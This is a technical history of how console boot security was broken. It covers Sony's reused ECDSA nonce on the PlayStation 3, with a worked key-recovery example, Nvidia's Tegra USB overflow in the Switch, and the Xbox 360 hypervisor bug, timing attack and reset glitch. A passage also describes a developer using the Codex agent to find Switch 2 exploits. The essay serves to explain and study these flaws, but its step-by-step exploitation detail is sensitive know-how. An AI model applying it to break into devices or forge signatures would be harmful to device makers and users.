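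The attackers used the revocation list to run code in an isolated core. The GameOS loader copied the list from the shared 8 KB into its protected memory before checking the signature. Copying first was sound practice, but the loader took the list's length from the list itself and never checked it. A list with a falsely large length overwrote the loader's own code with the attackers' instructions, which the isolated core then ran. Those instructions sent the loader's keys out of the core.

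According to slides by Bushing and colleagues, an oversized list in flash memory was enough to break the chain of trust on every console already sold. The list would take over the loader at each start-up, without a dongle. Owners could replace any corrected loader from Sony with the old one.

The keys the hackers extracted were for decrypting Sony's files and checking its signatures. If Sony's signature scheme had been sound, they could have read Sony's software and run their own on a console they had tampered with, but they could not have produced a file that an untouched console would accept.

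### Two signatures with the same secret number

Sony signed its software with ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm. The signer publishes a curve, a starting point *G* on it and a large prime number *n*. The private key is a number *d*, and the public key is the point reached by adding *d* copies of *G* under the curve's addition rule. Nobody knows a practical way to calculate *d* from that point when *n* is this large.

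To sign a file whose hash is *z*, the signer chooses a secret random number *k*, adds *G* to itself *k* times, and takes the horizontal coordinate of the result as *r*. Then the signer computes

*s* = (*z* + *rd*)/*k* mod *n*.

The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*). Dividing by *k* here means multiplying by the number whose product with *k* leaves remainder 1 when divided by *n*.

An attacker who sees one signature knows *z*, *r* and *s* but not *d* or *k*, and cannot solve one equation for two unknowns. Each further signature adds an equation, but if the signer chooses a fresh *k* each time, it also adds an unknown, so there is always one more unknown than there are equations.

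If the signer uses the same *k* twice, there are two equations and still only two unknowns. The repetition is also easy to see, because *r* depends only on *k* and so comes out the same both times. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the term *rd*:

*s*₁ − *s*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/*k*, and therefore *k* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/(*s*₁ − *s*₂).

Putting *k* back into the first equation gives the private key:

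*d* = (*s*₁*k* − *z*₁)/*r*.

In a small example with *n* = 101 and *r* = 5, the first file has *z*₁ = 20 and *s*₁ = 71, and the second has *z*₂ = 50 and *s*₂ = 74. Then *k* = (20 − 50)/(71 − 74) = −30/−3 = 10. The private key is *d* = (71 × 10 − 20)/5 = 690/5 = 138, or 37 modulo 101.

The attacker can now sign any file. For a file with hash 7, he needs an *s* such that 10*s* leaves the same remainder as 7 + 5 × 37 = 192 when divided by 101. That remainder is 91, so *s* = 100 works, because 1,000 also leaves 91. A device that holds the maker's public key will accept the pair (5, 100) as the maker's signature on the file.

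The example assumes a value for *r* rather than computing it from a curve, and its *n* is so small that anyone could find *d* by trying every possibility. In real systems *n* has about 160 bits or more, which makes that search infeasible. But the recovery takes the same few lines of arithmetic however large *n* is, and it does not require solving the hard problem that protects the key.

Sony had used the same *k* repeatedly. The details emerged in a newsgroup thread, Grieu's *Alleged recovery of PS3 ECDSA private key from signatures* (2010). One contributor quoted an observation that each loader's key had its own *k*, which followed no pattern but stayed the same across versions, as if Sony had treated it as part of the key. Another blamed a random number generator that Sony had failed to initialize properly. The first explanation fits better, because a generator stuck at its starting point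 would probably have given every key the same *k*.

The cryptographer Peter Gutmann wrote in the thread that ECDSA and its relatives are "extremely brittle". The form of RSA described earlier doesn't need a random number for signing, but Grieu listed several other ways RSA can fail, including a processor error during signing that can reveal the key. Still, Sony could easily have caught its mistake by signing two files and noticing that both signatures had the same *r*.

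### Which keys fell and what Sony could change

The algebra for recovering a signing key requires readable signatures, and Sony encrypted its signatures along with the rest of each file's header. Fail0verflow could therefore recover a key only where they had already broken into the loader that checked the signatures. By the day of the talk, they had the keys for GameOS, revocation lists and the packages that install software, but not those for the hypervisor or games. They expected the same algebra to work on the other loaders once somebody had decrypted them.

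Within days, Hotz broke the console's security one level deeper. SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011) reported on 3 January that he had published what people called the root key. It was the key for metldr, the loader that checks all the other loaders. With it, hackers could sign a loader that accepted any code, and metldr would run it. They could also decrypt Sony's remaining loaders and work out their signing keys. Owners no longer needed a dongle, because they could install altered system software that the console accepted as an official update.

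| Loader | What it checks | Could Sony update the loader? | When its signing key became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| bootldr | lv0, the first code on the main core | No | Published 2012 |
| metldr | The other loaders | No | January 2011 |
| Hypervisor loader | The hypervisor | Yes | After the December 2010 talk |
| GameOS loader | GameOS | Yes | December 2010 |
| Game loader | Games | Yes | After the December 2010 talk |

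Sony could quickly have chosen a new signing key, but the consoles it had already sold, more than 35 million by the figure in Bushing and colleagues' abstract, would go on accepting the old key's signatures. The old key's public counterpart was inside metldr on every one of them, and an update could not replace metldr. TechSpot's *Hacker releases PlayStation 3 root key* reported that only a change of hardware would help, and a fail0verflow member known as pytey told BBC News, in *iPhone hacker publishes secret Sony PlayStation 3 key*, that "there is no recovery from this".

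Sony sued Hotz but could not make the key secret again. In February 2011 an official Sony Twitter account, written in the voice of a fictional vice president, repeated the key to its followers after someone sent it to the account. Whoever ran the account apparently mistook the key for a move in a game of Battleships, judging by the reply in HITBSecNews' *Sony tweets 'secret' key at heart of PS3 jailbreak case* (2011).

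Pytey was too pessimistic, at least for a while. Later in January 2011, Sony released its next firmware, version 3.56, with new keys and began choosing *k* properly when signing. A later update stopped relying on metldr and moved the other loaders into lv0, which bootldr decrypted with a key nobody had published. Sony also changed metldr in later models. A commenter on Schneier on Security (2012) compared the contest to peeling an onion, with Sony responding to each broken layer by updating the one beneath it. Owners who stayed on the old firmware could still run their own code, but new games required new firmware, and another commenter thought this requirement had severely limited what pirates gained.

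In October 2012, a group of hackers published the keys for lv0, the last layer to be broken. *PlayStation 3 hack is decryption jolt for Sony* (2012) reports that they said they had meant to keep the keys private and released them only because they feared others would make money from their work. The console's structure suggests that this break was more serious than earlier ones, although the same article cited people close to Sony who were not convinced. Bootldr was permanent, so Sony could not change the key that opened lv0 on consoles already sold, and there was no lower layer to fall back on. Once hackers had decrypted lv0, they could also read its older signatures, which had the same flaw as the rest, according to one of the blog's commenters.

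### A flaw in the console and a flaw at Sony

The USB bug, the permissive hypervisor and the unchecked length were flaws in the console. An expert who took a PlayStation 3 apart could have found them, and Sony could correct them in new software or new models. The repeated *k* was a flaw in how Sony made signatures on its own premises. The console's signature-checking code worked correctly and accepted forged files because their signatures were valid, so even a thorough inspection of the hardware and that code would not have revealed this flaw. One commenter on Schneier's blog was amused that the Cell had a built-in hardware random number generator, but a generator in the customer's console could not help with signatures that Sony made elsewhere.

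The two kinds of flaw also made each other worse. An ECDSA signature should be safe to publish, but Sony's were safe only while the console's encryption hid them. The secrecy of Sony's private signing key therefore depended on a secret stored in a device the attacker held. The unchecked length in one loader would have been a serious break by itself, as fail0verflow said, but because of the repeated *k*, it also let them recover the private key and sign code as Sony.

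Reports about the PlayStation 5 show why the type of leaked key matters. In November 2021, Fail0verflow claimed to have keys that decrypted the console's firmware, according to Schneier on Security's *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5* (2021). Around the turn of 2026, somebody published what appeared to be its boot ROM keys. If they are genuine, they let hackers decrypt and study the bootloader, according to Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked*, but they do not by themselves let anyone run unsigned code. Sony had not commented when the article appeared.

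Hackers can look for bugs in code they have decrypted, but they still have to find one. By the end of September 2026 they had an exploit, Relapse, that worked on almost every version of the PlayStation 5's firmware, according to TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026). Three weeks later Campbell (2026), in *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked*, described a video that appeared to show that the newest version's kernel had been broken too.

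## The Nintendo Switch and an error in permanent boot code

Sony responded to the loss of the PlayStation 3's root key by moving its checks to another layer. Nintendo could not do this with the Switch, because the mistake was in the permanent boot ROM. The console went on sale in March 2017 with a Tegra X1, a general-purpose chip that Nvidia also sold for tablets and television boxes. In April 2018, hackers published a way to take control of the chip before it checked any signatures. They called the flaw Fusée Gelée, and it is listed as CVE-2018-6242. The boot code failed to check one length, and every Switch made until then had this flaw.

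### A length taken on trust

A new Tegra chip has no software to boot, so Nvidia gave its boot ROM a recovery mode that accepts a program over USB. Factories use this mode to load a device's first software, and repairers use it to revive a device whose storage has failed. According to fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit*, recovery mode normally loads only signed programs. But any owner could enter it without opening the Switch's case or soldering.

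*Vulnerability Disclosure*, Katherine Temkin's report for the hacking group ReSwitched, describes code she reconstructed from a boot ROM extracted from a vulnerable chip. In recovery mode, the chip receives a command and a program from the attached computer, stores both in memory, and only then verifies the signature. While it waits for the data, it must also answer routine USB requests. One of these is for the status of the connection, and the correct reply is two bytes long. The request also sets a maximum reply length, which can be as high as 65,535 bytes. Under the USB standard, the device should send that amount or the amount it has, whichever is smaller. For three kinds of request, Nvidia's code instead copied as many bytes as the maximum allowed.

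In a much smaller invented chip, the buffer for outgoing answers has 8 slots. The next 4 slots belong to the stack, where the processor keeps temporary data. Slot 12 holds the return address, in this example 40, which is where the processor should continue in the program after answering. The status is 2 values long, and the memory after it holds values the computer has already sent.

The computer requests 12 values. Correct code would compare 12 with the answer's actual length, 2, and copy only 2 values. The faulty code copies all 12, and the last 10 are the attacker's. The first 8 values fill the buffer, and the other 4 overwrite data the processor had saved. The attacker has set the last value to 70, the location of his own program. When the processor finishes its answer, it reads slot 12 and continues from 70 instead of 40.

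Nvidia's code did compare two lengths, but only after making the copy, to decide how much to send. By then, both lengths were the value the computer had supplied.

Software on an ordinary PC would probably have had some protection from such an overflow. Many programs place a known value next to the return address and stop if it has changed. Operating systems also load programs at unpredictable locations and prevent the processor from running data as code. Temkin found none of these measures in the boot ROM, and supposed that Nvidia had left out the known value to save memory and keep the code simple. Microsoft's engineers had limited what they put in the Xbox's boot ROM for similar reasons.

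### Why the signatures did not matter

The processor never reached the chip's signature check, which came later in the same routine, so an attacker needed neither a signing key nor a weakness in the cryptography.

The boot ROM normally finishes by blocking access to its own code and to the fuses that hold the console's keys. The overflow gave an attacker control before this happened, so the attacker could read the keys and use them to decrypt Nintendo's software. The attacker could also boot another operating system, or a version of Nintendo's with its checks removed.

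He did not get Nintendo's signing keys, so an untouched Switch, unlike an untouched PlayStation 3, still would not run hackers' software. Owners also had to repeat the attack over USB at each start-up. But fail0verflow noted that the attack left the console's built-in storage unchanged, so Nintendo's existing software could not detect it. An owner could run Linux from a memory card and later return to the normal system.

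By then, Nintendo had sold well over 15 million vulnerable consoles, according to Wccftech's *New Nintendo Switch Units Can't Be Exploited via the "Fusée Gelée" Hack*. An update could change only the software in flash memory, and an owner could enter recovery mode before the chip read any of it.

### Three groups and a deadline

Temkin told Nvidia and other companies about the flaw privately and planned to publish on 15 June 2018, or earlier if another group released a working attack. She thought this might happen because Team Xecuter, a group that sold piracy devices, had already announced a Switch product that seemed to use the same flaw or an equivalent one. In her report she argued that the public was better off knowing what such groups already knew.

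Fail0verflow had found the flaw independently. The group first mentioned its exploit publicly in early January, according to TechCrunch, and reported the flaw to Google because many Android devices used Tegra chips. It gave Google 90 days, ending on 25 April, so it must have made the report in late January. The group thought the bug was "so obvious" that someone else would eventually publish it.

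Somebody else made the flaw public on 23 April. ReSwitched released Temkin's report and a demonstration program the same day, more than seven weeks ahead of her schedule, and fail0verflow followed with its own exploit and a version of Linux for the console. A longer delay would have given Nintendo more time to change its production line, but could not have protected consoles already sold.

### Corrections burned into fuses

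The factory could correct the boot ROM without making a new chip. *Fuses*, a page on the Switch hackers' wiki SwitchBrew, explains that workers can burn a small set of corrections into the chip's fuses. At each start-up, the boot ROM reads these corrections and sets up a circuit that substitutes new values for selected parts of the permanent code.

SwitchBrew also describes individual corrections. One stops the copying routine from overwriting the stack, a step Fusée Gelée requires. Another doubles the maximum length of the random pauses scattered through the boot ROM, which make it harder for an attacker to time a glitch.

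Nintendo could burn these corrections into a console only before it left the factory, so it could not repair boot ROM errors reported later. Before a device ships, its maker sets a fuse that marks it as finished, and NVIDIA's developer guide warns that this blocks further fuse writes. Some fuses are exempt, including those Nintendo uses to count software versions, but Temkin confirmed that the ones for boot ROM corrections are not. The restriction is sensible because an attacker who could write corrections might use them to remove the signature check.

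Corrected consoles were in shops by July 2018. The hacker SciresM found that some new units resisted the attack. Temkin doubted that they contained Mariko, the redesigned chip that hackers were expecting. Nintendo had most likely used the old chip's fuses to correct the error.

These corrections did not fix the rest of the boot ROM, which fail0verflow said contained many bugs, several of which more than one person had found. *Methodically Defeating Nintendo Switch Security* (2019) describes how another team combined attacks on the console's web browser with analysis of its boot code. The team eventually ran their own instructions in a high-security mode of a separate security processor inside the chip.

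### The 2019 chip and its modchips

Nintendo introduced the Mariko chip in August 2019, in a Switch with a longer battery life, and used it in the smaller Switch Lite a month later. The USB attack did not work on Mariko. Pirates turned to modchips that used fault injection to make the processor accept an unsigned loader.

Team Xecuter started selling such modchips in 2020 for about $50. They worked on both the revised consoles and the corrected 2018 units. American prosecutors charged members of the group that autumn, but other manufacturers copied the design. In 2023 hobbyists released free software that did the same job on a Raspberry Pi microcontroller, a mass-produced part that cost about $1, or $4 on a ready-made board.

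Fitting one was still difficult. The installer had to open the console and solder to tiny components close to the processor, where a slip could ruin the machine, and many owners paid a repairer to do it. The owner of an early Switch, by contrast, needed little more than a computer and a cable. Nintendo's fix therefore still made modification somewhat harder, much more because of the skill required than the price of the parts.

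### The Switch 2 at the end of 2026

The Switch 2 came out in June 2025 with a new Nvidia chip, the T239. According to SwitchBrew's *Switch 2*, its main cores can attach a cryptographic tag to a return address so the processor can detect an overwritten address. The chip also appears to encrypt parts of main memory. Someone tapping the memory bus would see only scrambled data from those parts, and altering it would produce random bytes. But the chip does not authenticate the data, so an attacker might be able to restore an earlier value at the same address. Games are in the unencrypted part, presumably because encryption would slow them down.

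Hackers have so far broken into the Switch 2's software but not its start-up process. *Nintendo Doubles Down on Switch 2 Security* (De Meo, 2026) reported that in July 2026 a developer known as Gezine found an exploit that worked offline on every firmware version but gave an attacker only the privileges of an ordinary program.

A more serious attack followed in October. In *jailbreaking the switch 2*, Hajhamid (2026) described about two weeks of work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He connected Codex to an original Switch and a Switch 2 so that it could see their screens and send controller inputs. He also gave it a motorised lever to press the power button after a crash.

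Codex first attacked the Switch 2's browser and diverted its execution. Turning this into general control looked difficult, partly because of the protected return addresses and partly because the browser's code was in memory that programs could run but not read. Hajhamid turned instead to games for the original Switch, which the Switch 2 can also run. These games were written for a processor without address tags. Their code was also readable, because hackers had already broken the original console's root of trust and could decrypt its software.

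Hajhamid chose SmileBASIC 4, a program for writing simple games. When a user deleted items from a list, the program added the starting position to the number of items and checked that the total did not exceed the list's length. Codex found that a large enough total wrapped round to a negative number, which passed the check. This gave Hajhamid control of SmileBASIC, but not of the console. He then attacked the system service that handles files, which he expected to resemble the one on the original Switch. The service copied some file names into a fixed amount of memory without checking that they would fit, much as Nvidia's boot ROM had done with its USB responses.

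Hajhamid could then run his own code with the privileges of that service and other ordinary system services. He published the exploit on 22 October, and within four days hackers were copying games off the console, according to Walker's *Nintendo Shuts Down Switch 2 Jailbreak, Sending Hackers Back To Square One* (2026). But the exploit did not affect the boot chain or survive a restart. According to Gaming Reinvented's *ns2jb Switch 2 Jailbreak Released* (2026), it also came with no replacement system software.

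Nintendo could therefore fix it. SmileBASIC disappeared from its online shop, and on 10 November firmware 23.5.0 fixed the flaw in the operating system. Doolan (2026), in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit*, quoted the Nintendo specialist OatmealDome. He said attackers could still take over SmileBASIC and another game, *Civilization VII*, but could no longer escape from them. Walker thought the next break could be many years away. This seems optimistic for a software break, given how quickly Hajhamid and Codex found one. As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a break of the Switch 2's boot chain.

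### One supplier's error in many products

Nintendo did not write the faulty code. Temkin believed that the flaw affected every Tegra chip before the X2, which Nvidia launched in 2016, and she used the Switch only as an example of a well-secured device. The Tegra X1 was also in Nvidia's Shield and Google's Pixel C tablet, according to Tom's Hardware's *Reported Nvidia Tegra X1-Based Vulnerability Affects Every Nintendo Switch Made To Date*. Toradex's *Information about NVIDIA® Tegra USB Recovery Mode Vulnerability* (2018) listed industrial computer modules with three older generations of Tegra as possibly affected. The error had apparently remained through successive generations for years before the chip appeared in a popular console and enough people had a reason to look for it.

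The harm the flaw did depended on what each product used the chip for. Toradex planned no action because the flaw mattered only to customers who relied on secure boot. The flaw could also be useful, and yifan.lu's *Unbricking SHIELD TV (2015) with a Bootrom Exploit* (2022) describes using it to plan the repair of a dead television box.

Cisco (2018), whose meeting-room video units had the same chip, was able to protect units it had already sold. Its update permanently disabled recovery mode, even if older software was reinstalled. The error remained in the boot ROM, but attackers could no longer reach it. Cisco did not explain the method, which may have depended on a setting that Cisco had left changeable and Nintendo had locked.

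Nvidia could fix flaws in code that ran after the boot ROM. In 2019 the researcher Triszka Balázs revealed a flaw in a later Tegra loader that also defeated secure boot. Nvidia fixed it with an ordinary update, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia Quietly Patches Tegra 'Selfblow' Exploit*. The Switch used a different loader, so it was never vulnerable. A company that buys a chip can replace the supplier's loader, but it can't change the boot ROM.

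The newer Tegra X2 also has a flaw in its boot ROM. Nvidia said in 2018 that the X2 did not have the Fusée Gelée flaw. In December 2025, at the Chaos Communication Congress, Elise Amber Katze's *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* presented a different flaw, in the chip's USB recovery mode, that affects every X2. Katze had started with a Magic Leap headset whose maker was shutting down the servers it needed, and used fault injection to read the boot ROM. The same chip runs two versions of Tesla's Autopilot, so her work also broke the secure boot of cars that use them.

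Nvidia designed the Switch 2's T239 chip to Nintendo's specifications, but it has much in common with the T234 in Nvidia's Orin computers for robots and vehicles. If the two also share boot code, an error found in one could expose the other to attack.

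## The Xbox 360 and faults induced in correct code

Nvidia's boot ROM had a programming error that an owner could exploit with a computer and a cable. Nobody has reported such an error in the boot ROM of the Xbox 360, which Microsoft launched in November 2005. An update introduced one serious flaw into the console's hypervisor, which Microsoft corrected after ten weeks. Hackers spent the next few years finding ways to return consoles to the flawed version. In 2011 they published a method that made the processor carry out a correct check wrongly, so it worked even when the code they attacked had no flaw.

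### What Microsoft changed after the first Xbox

For the Xbox 360, Microsoft had IBM adapt a processor instead of buying a standard one. The boot ROM moved into the processor, so its code no longer crossed the circuit board, and it grew from 512 bytes to 32 KB, enough for code that verifies RSA signatures. *Stratégies de défense et d’attaque* (Benadjila and Renard, 2015), a study from the French government's cybersecurity agency, describes how the boot ROM copied a loader from flash into memory inside the processor chip, decrypted it and verified Microsoft's signature. The loader checked the next stage against a hash it carried, and later stages started the hypervisor and the kernel.

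The main memory was still outside the processor, so the processor encrypted code before writing it there, using a new key at each start-up. For about a megabyte of memory, it also stored a hash of each 128-byte block on the chip and reset itself if a block came back altered. This easily covered the hypervisor, whose code took up about 128 KB. The code of games and the kernel was encrypted but not hashed, so the processor could not detect changes to it. Most of their data had neither protection, because the graphics chip and other devices needed to read it.

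Only the hypervisor had full control of the machine. It verified a signature before letting any memory run as code, and it never let a game write to executable memory. An attacker who overflowed a buffer in a game could still divert the game into pieces of Microsoft's code, but could not run his own instructions.

The processor also had 768 fuses. The first time each console started, it burned its own random 128-bit key into some of them. Others counted updates, up to about 80, and a small separate group could block old versions of the first loader.

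Microsoft protected game discs less carefully. The console relied on the disc drive to check whether a disc was genuine, and by 2006 pirates had altered the drive's software to report copies as genuine. An exact copy still had Microsoft's valid signature, so the hypervisor accepted it. Microsoft could only ban consoles with altered drives from its online service. The people who went on attacking the processor mostly wanted to run Linux and their own programs.

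### Half of a number

The flaw first appeared in kernel version 4532, on 31 October 2006. A game or the kernel requests a service from the hypervisor by number, which had to be below 97 in that version. The hypervisor compared only the lower 32 bits of this 64-bit number with the limit, but used all 64 bits to look up the service in a table.

A check that reads only the last four digits of an eight-digit number accepts 20000070 as 70, but the look-up still goes to entry 20000070. On the 360, the upper half of an address determined whether the processor decrypted and checked the memory it was reading. By choosing the right upper half, an attacker could make the hypervisor read its table as unprotected memory and jump to wherever an entry the attacker had altered pointed.

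The attacker first had to alter that memory, and hackers did so with the game *King Kong*. The game's signature did not cover its shaders, which are small programs that run on the graphics chip, and that chip could write anywhere in memory. An owner with a modified disc drive could therefore run a copy of the game with a hostile shader.

The finder, who signed *Xbox 360 Hypervisor Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* as Anonymous Hacker (2007), had unsigned code running 16 days after the kernel's release. Microsoft received the details on 3 January 2007 and released a fix six days later. The advisory came out at the end of February, and its only recommendation to owners was to remove a component the console needed to blow fuses.

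Huang, who had broken the first Xbox, was still impressed by the design. In *Xbox 360 Hypervisor Privilege Escalation Vulnerability*, a post on his Bunnie Studios blog, he wrote that its architects had "executed their solution almost flawlessly". Kernels older than 4532 did not have the flaw, and one later researcher thought a compiler, which translates source code into instructions, had probably introduced it.

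### Guessing a secret one byte at a time

Microsoft sent the fix to every console that went online, so most owners could use the flaw only by going back to kernel 4532 or its successor, 4548, which both had it. The console guarded against such downgrades by comparing its fuses with a version counter in flash. To stop owners editing the counter, the console stored a 16-byte check value beside it, calculated from the counter, part of the loader and the console's own secret key. An owner without the key would have to guess one of 2^128 possible values.

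The loader compared the stored value with the correct one a byte at a time and stopped at the first difference, so a guess with the right first byte took slightly longer to fail. A hacker called arnezami realized that an owner could use this delay to find each byte separately. The owner tries up to 256 values for the first byte, keeps the one that takes longer, and moves on to the next byte. This takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, compared with up to 2^128 if all 16 bytes had to be guessed together.

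*Timing Attack*, a page by Free60, the project that brought Linux to the console, put the difference at about 2,200 microseconds, which cheap equipment could measure. Free60 reported that the average search took about 70 minutes, with 2,048 guesses at about two seconds each. In September 2007, Hackaday's *Timing Attack XBox 360 Kernel Downgrade* announced that the attack had gone from a proof of concept to a full release.

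With the right check value, an owner could start the original 2005 software, update it to kernel 4532 and run the altered *King Kong*. The owner could then read the console's secret key from its fuses and use it to calculate other check values. This made it possible to choose which of Microsoft's versions the console ran, though the owner still could not sign code.

The remedy is a comparison that always examines all 16 bytes and so always takes the same time. Arnezami pointed out that releasing a new loader with this comparison would not be enough, since owners would reinstall the old one. Another hacker, tmbinc, replied that Microsoft could burn a fuse to stop the old loader from running. Microsoft eventually changed the comparison and burned the fuse.

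In 2009, owners found another way to return to the vulnerable software, through a factory mode. If the version record in flash contained only zeros, the console skipped the check so that workers could test units that did not yet have keys. Hackers had known about the mode since 2007 but thought it useless because it started only the 2005 software, which lacked the hypervisor flaw. Microsoft then encrypted the next loader with each console's own key. Benadjila and Renard suggest that this made the company feel safe enough to let factory mode apply updates.

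Hackers saw the change because they could decrypt the new loader with one console's key, which they had obtained through the timing attack. They had no key for later models. Free60's *The JTAG / SMC Hack* explains that they worked out most of the missing loaders by making the changes they expected Microsoft to have made, then confirmed the result with the hash stored in the previous stage. Every model on sale could then start kernel 4532. Microsoft responded in August 2009 by replacing nearly the whole start-up chain on every console and burning fuses to block the old one. Benadjila and Renard reported that about one console in a thousand stopped working.

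### How a fault defeats a correct check

A processor works in steps set by its clock. During each step, signals pass through chains of tiny switches, and at the next tick the processor stores whatever values have arrived. Its designers guarantee correct results only if the voltage, the clock and the control signals stay within certain limits. Outside those limits, a few signals may arrive late or a few stored values may be lost while the rest of the chip keeps working. The processor has no general way to detect these errors, so it executes the next instruction with a wrong value.

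Fault injection deliberately uses this effect. The attacker briefly lowers the voltage, distorts the clock or pulses the reset line. If the disturbance is too weak, nothing happens, and if it is too strong, the processor crashes or restarts. Between these extremes, the processor makes a mistake and continues. The disturbance usually doesn't damage the processor, so the attacker can try again.

Timing is the hard part, because the attacker must hit one check among millions of instructions. The 360's processor ran at 3.2 billion clock cycles a second, and DeBusschere and McCambridge (2012), in *Modern Game Console Exploitation*, say most hackers thought a glitch would be too difficult or too expensive. Free60's *The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack* reports that a hacker called GliGli, who tried it anyway, found with his colleagues that a very short reset pulse, sent while the processor was running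 slowly, changed how the code ran instead of restarting the processor.

The console's design made this easier than necessary. On the older models, the attackers could use a signal on the board to slow the processor by a factor of 128. The console also reported each stage of start-up on diagnostic contacts, so the attackers could see when a hash comparison was beginning. Attackers had used the same contacts in the timing attack four years earlier, but Microsoft had kept them so that its repairers could diagnose faulty consoles.

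The comparison routine returned 0 if two hashes matched and a nonzero number otherwise. GliGli's group reported that the pulse made it return "no differences". Positive Labs' *Xbox 360 security in details*, by a hardware researcher who later improved the attack, traces the fault to simple arithmetic instructions, including the one that copied the result from one place in the processor to another. The pulse could not alter the comparison instruction or the branch after it.

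Suppose the hashes differ and the routine returns 1. The pulse arrives while that value is being copied, and the copy comes out as 0. The branch then works as intended, treating 0 as a match and starting the attacker's loader. The code had no bug in the usual sense, but it followed the common convention of using 0 for a match, and the fault produced a 0.

### What unlimited retries do

Free60 put the average success rate at about 25% per try. If *p* is the chance that one try works and the tries are independent, the attacker needs 1/*p* tries on average, and the chance of at least one success within *n* tries is

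1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 0.25, this gives four tries on average and a 94% chance of success within ten.

| Chance per try | Average tries needed | Success within 10 tries | Within 100 | Within 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The lower rows show why a defence that only makes glitches less likely may not help much. Later versions of the attack made about one try a second, so an attack that works once in a thousand tries succeeds in about 17 minutes on average.

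The small controller that manages the power in Microsoft's consoles stopped after five failed restarts and showed red lights. The hackers replaced its software with a version that kept restarting the console. Even the original limit would have done little to stop a patient owner, who could switch the console off and on again. A useful limit would need a counter that keeps its value when the power is off.

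On the older models, the attack usually succeeded within 30 seconds of switching on, but it sometimes took a few minutes. The owner had to open the console only once, to fit a small circuit, but the attack had to run again at every start-up.

### Why Microsoft could not revoke the weak stage

On the slimmer 2010 model, Microsoft split the first loader in two to make rollback harder. The boot ROM verified the signature on the first half. The first half decrypted the second with the console's own key and compared its hash with the expected value. The second half read the fuses to check whether its version was still allowed.

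GliGli's group attacked the check that the bootloader's first half ran on its second half. The first half never read the fuses, so the group's substitute second half could ignore them. Microsoft could have written a stronger first half, but owners would have reinstalled the old one, which still had a valid signature. Only the boot ROM could have rejected the old version, and Microsoft couldn't change the boot ROM. If Microsoft had put the fuse check in the first half, it could at least have blocked the old version with an update.

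The attackers also had to encrypt their substitute without knowing the console's key. Microsoft again used RC4, the cipher from the first Xbox. Anyone who knows both the original and the encrypted byte can calculate the keystream byte and use it to encrypt a different byte. The group guessed that the second half began with the same few bytes as the loader on older consoles, which they could read. This gave them enough keystream to encrypt a tiny program that output the console's key. The glitch defeated the hash comparison that Microsoft had added to catch this kind of substitution.

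The original attack on older consoles targeted a loader that did read the fuses, and Microsoft revoked that loader with an update that also made the comparison more robust. But the update brought the split loader to those consoles too, and hackers adapted the attack to the split loader.

Microsoft needed new hardware to stop the glitch. According to Benadjila and Renard, a revision that appeared soon after the attack had no defence because its design was already too far along. The Winchester revision of 2014 added a defence, and Positive Labs calls that revision immune. By then the Xbox One, with boot code written to withstand such faults, had been on sale for months.

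### From modchip to no modchip

For almost six years, owners of the slimmer model had only a slow version of the attack, which often took several minutes to start the console. Nobody had found the signal that slowed the processor sharply on that model, so hackers used a different control that slowed it only about threefold. The clock it produced also varied slightly between attempts, which disrupted the attack's timing.

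In 2021, the researcher behind the Positive Labs account sold the last of his console parts because he thought the 360's era was over. He became interested again after helping a friend buy a used one for about $30. Soon afterwards, somebody posted detailed circuit diagrams of the slimmer models with the missing signal marked. The signal slowed the processor by a factor of 640, which gave him much more time to place the pulse, and the modified consoles started almost at once.

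The researcher then removed the need for a modchip by adding the glitch program to the controller that managed the console's power and fans. This controller was already connected to the processor's reset line, and owners could rewrite its software. Microsoft's loader normally checked that software, but factory mode skipped the check. The controller then glitched the processor at every start-up. Owners still had to open the console and do some soldering. The method, RGH3, starts the slimmer models almost instantly and most older ones within a few seconds, though it mostly fails on the two earliest designs.

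Hackers kept the original idea and spent a decade removing its drawbacks, with no single discovery responsible for the improvement. They were helped by leaked documents and by old consoles cheap enough to ruin.

### A second hypervisor flaw after eighteen years

Benadjila and Renard reported in 2015 that nobody had published another vulnerability in the hypervisor since 2007. One came out on 3 March 2025. In *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2*, a post on I Code 4 Coffee, the security engineer Ryan Miceli describes Bad Update, an attack that took him about two and a half months to develop. It works on the console's latest software and needs no hardware modification.

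Miceli began with a malformed saved game for *Tony Hawk's American Wasteland*, which gave him control of the game but not of the hypervisor. He then targeted memory that was encrypted but not hashed. The console varied the encryption each time it reused a piece of this memory, but each piece had only 1,024 variations. A function for game developers let him encrypt data of his choice at a given address. He could save the result, wait until the console happened to use the same variation again, and write his encrypted data over Microsoft's.

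The hypervisor itself was in hashed memory, where this would not work. But it could run small programs that Microsoft had signed for special jobs. One of them, which updated the loader, kept some of its working data in memory without hashes because the data was slightly too large for a 64 KB block of the better-protected kind. Miceli changed an address in that data while the program was running, so the program overwrote part of the hypervisor.

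The attack depends on changing the address at the right moment. It succeeds about 35% of the time, can take up to half an hour, and has to be repeated whenever the console is switched off. Miceli still recommends the glitch to people who want a modified console. Bad Update would be more useful to owners who cannot solder, and perhaps to those with a Winchester console, since defences against glitches would not stop it. Miceli reported the flaw to Microsoft but did not know whether the company would fix it. *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor*, a post on the Tildes forum, soon mentioned another entry point through a free *Rock Band* demo, which would mean owners did not need a copy of the Tony Hawk game.

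### Good software and a narrow threat model

Miceli considers the hypervisor one of the most secure pieces of code Microsoft has ever written, and the record supports him. Tmbinc, one of the hackers who knew the console best, held that Microsoft had designed it to be secure against software attacks but not against timing attacks and glitches. On this view, the engineers did excellent work on a problem they had defined too narrowly.

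This is accurate for the hypervisor but rather generous to the rest of the software. The comparison that stopped early was a software mistake, which Microsoft could have avoided with a few extra instructions. Relaxing the factory mode and checking the fuses one stage too late were also software mistakes. All three were in the start-up code, where they were hardest to repair.

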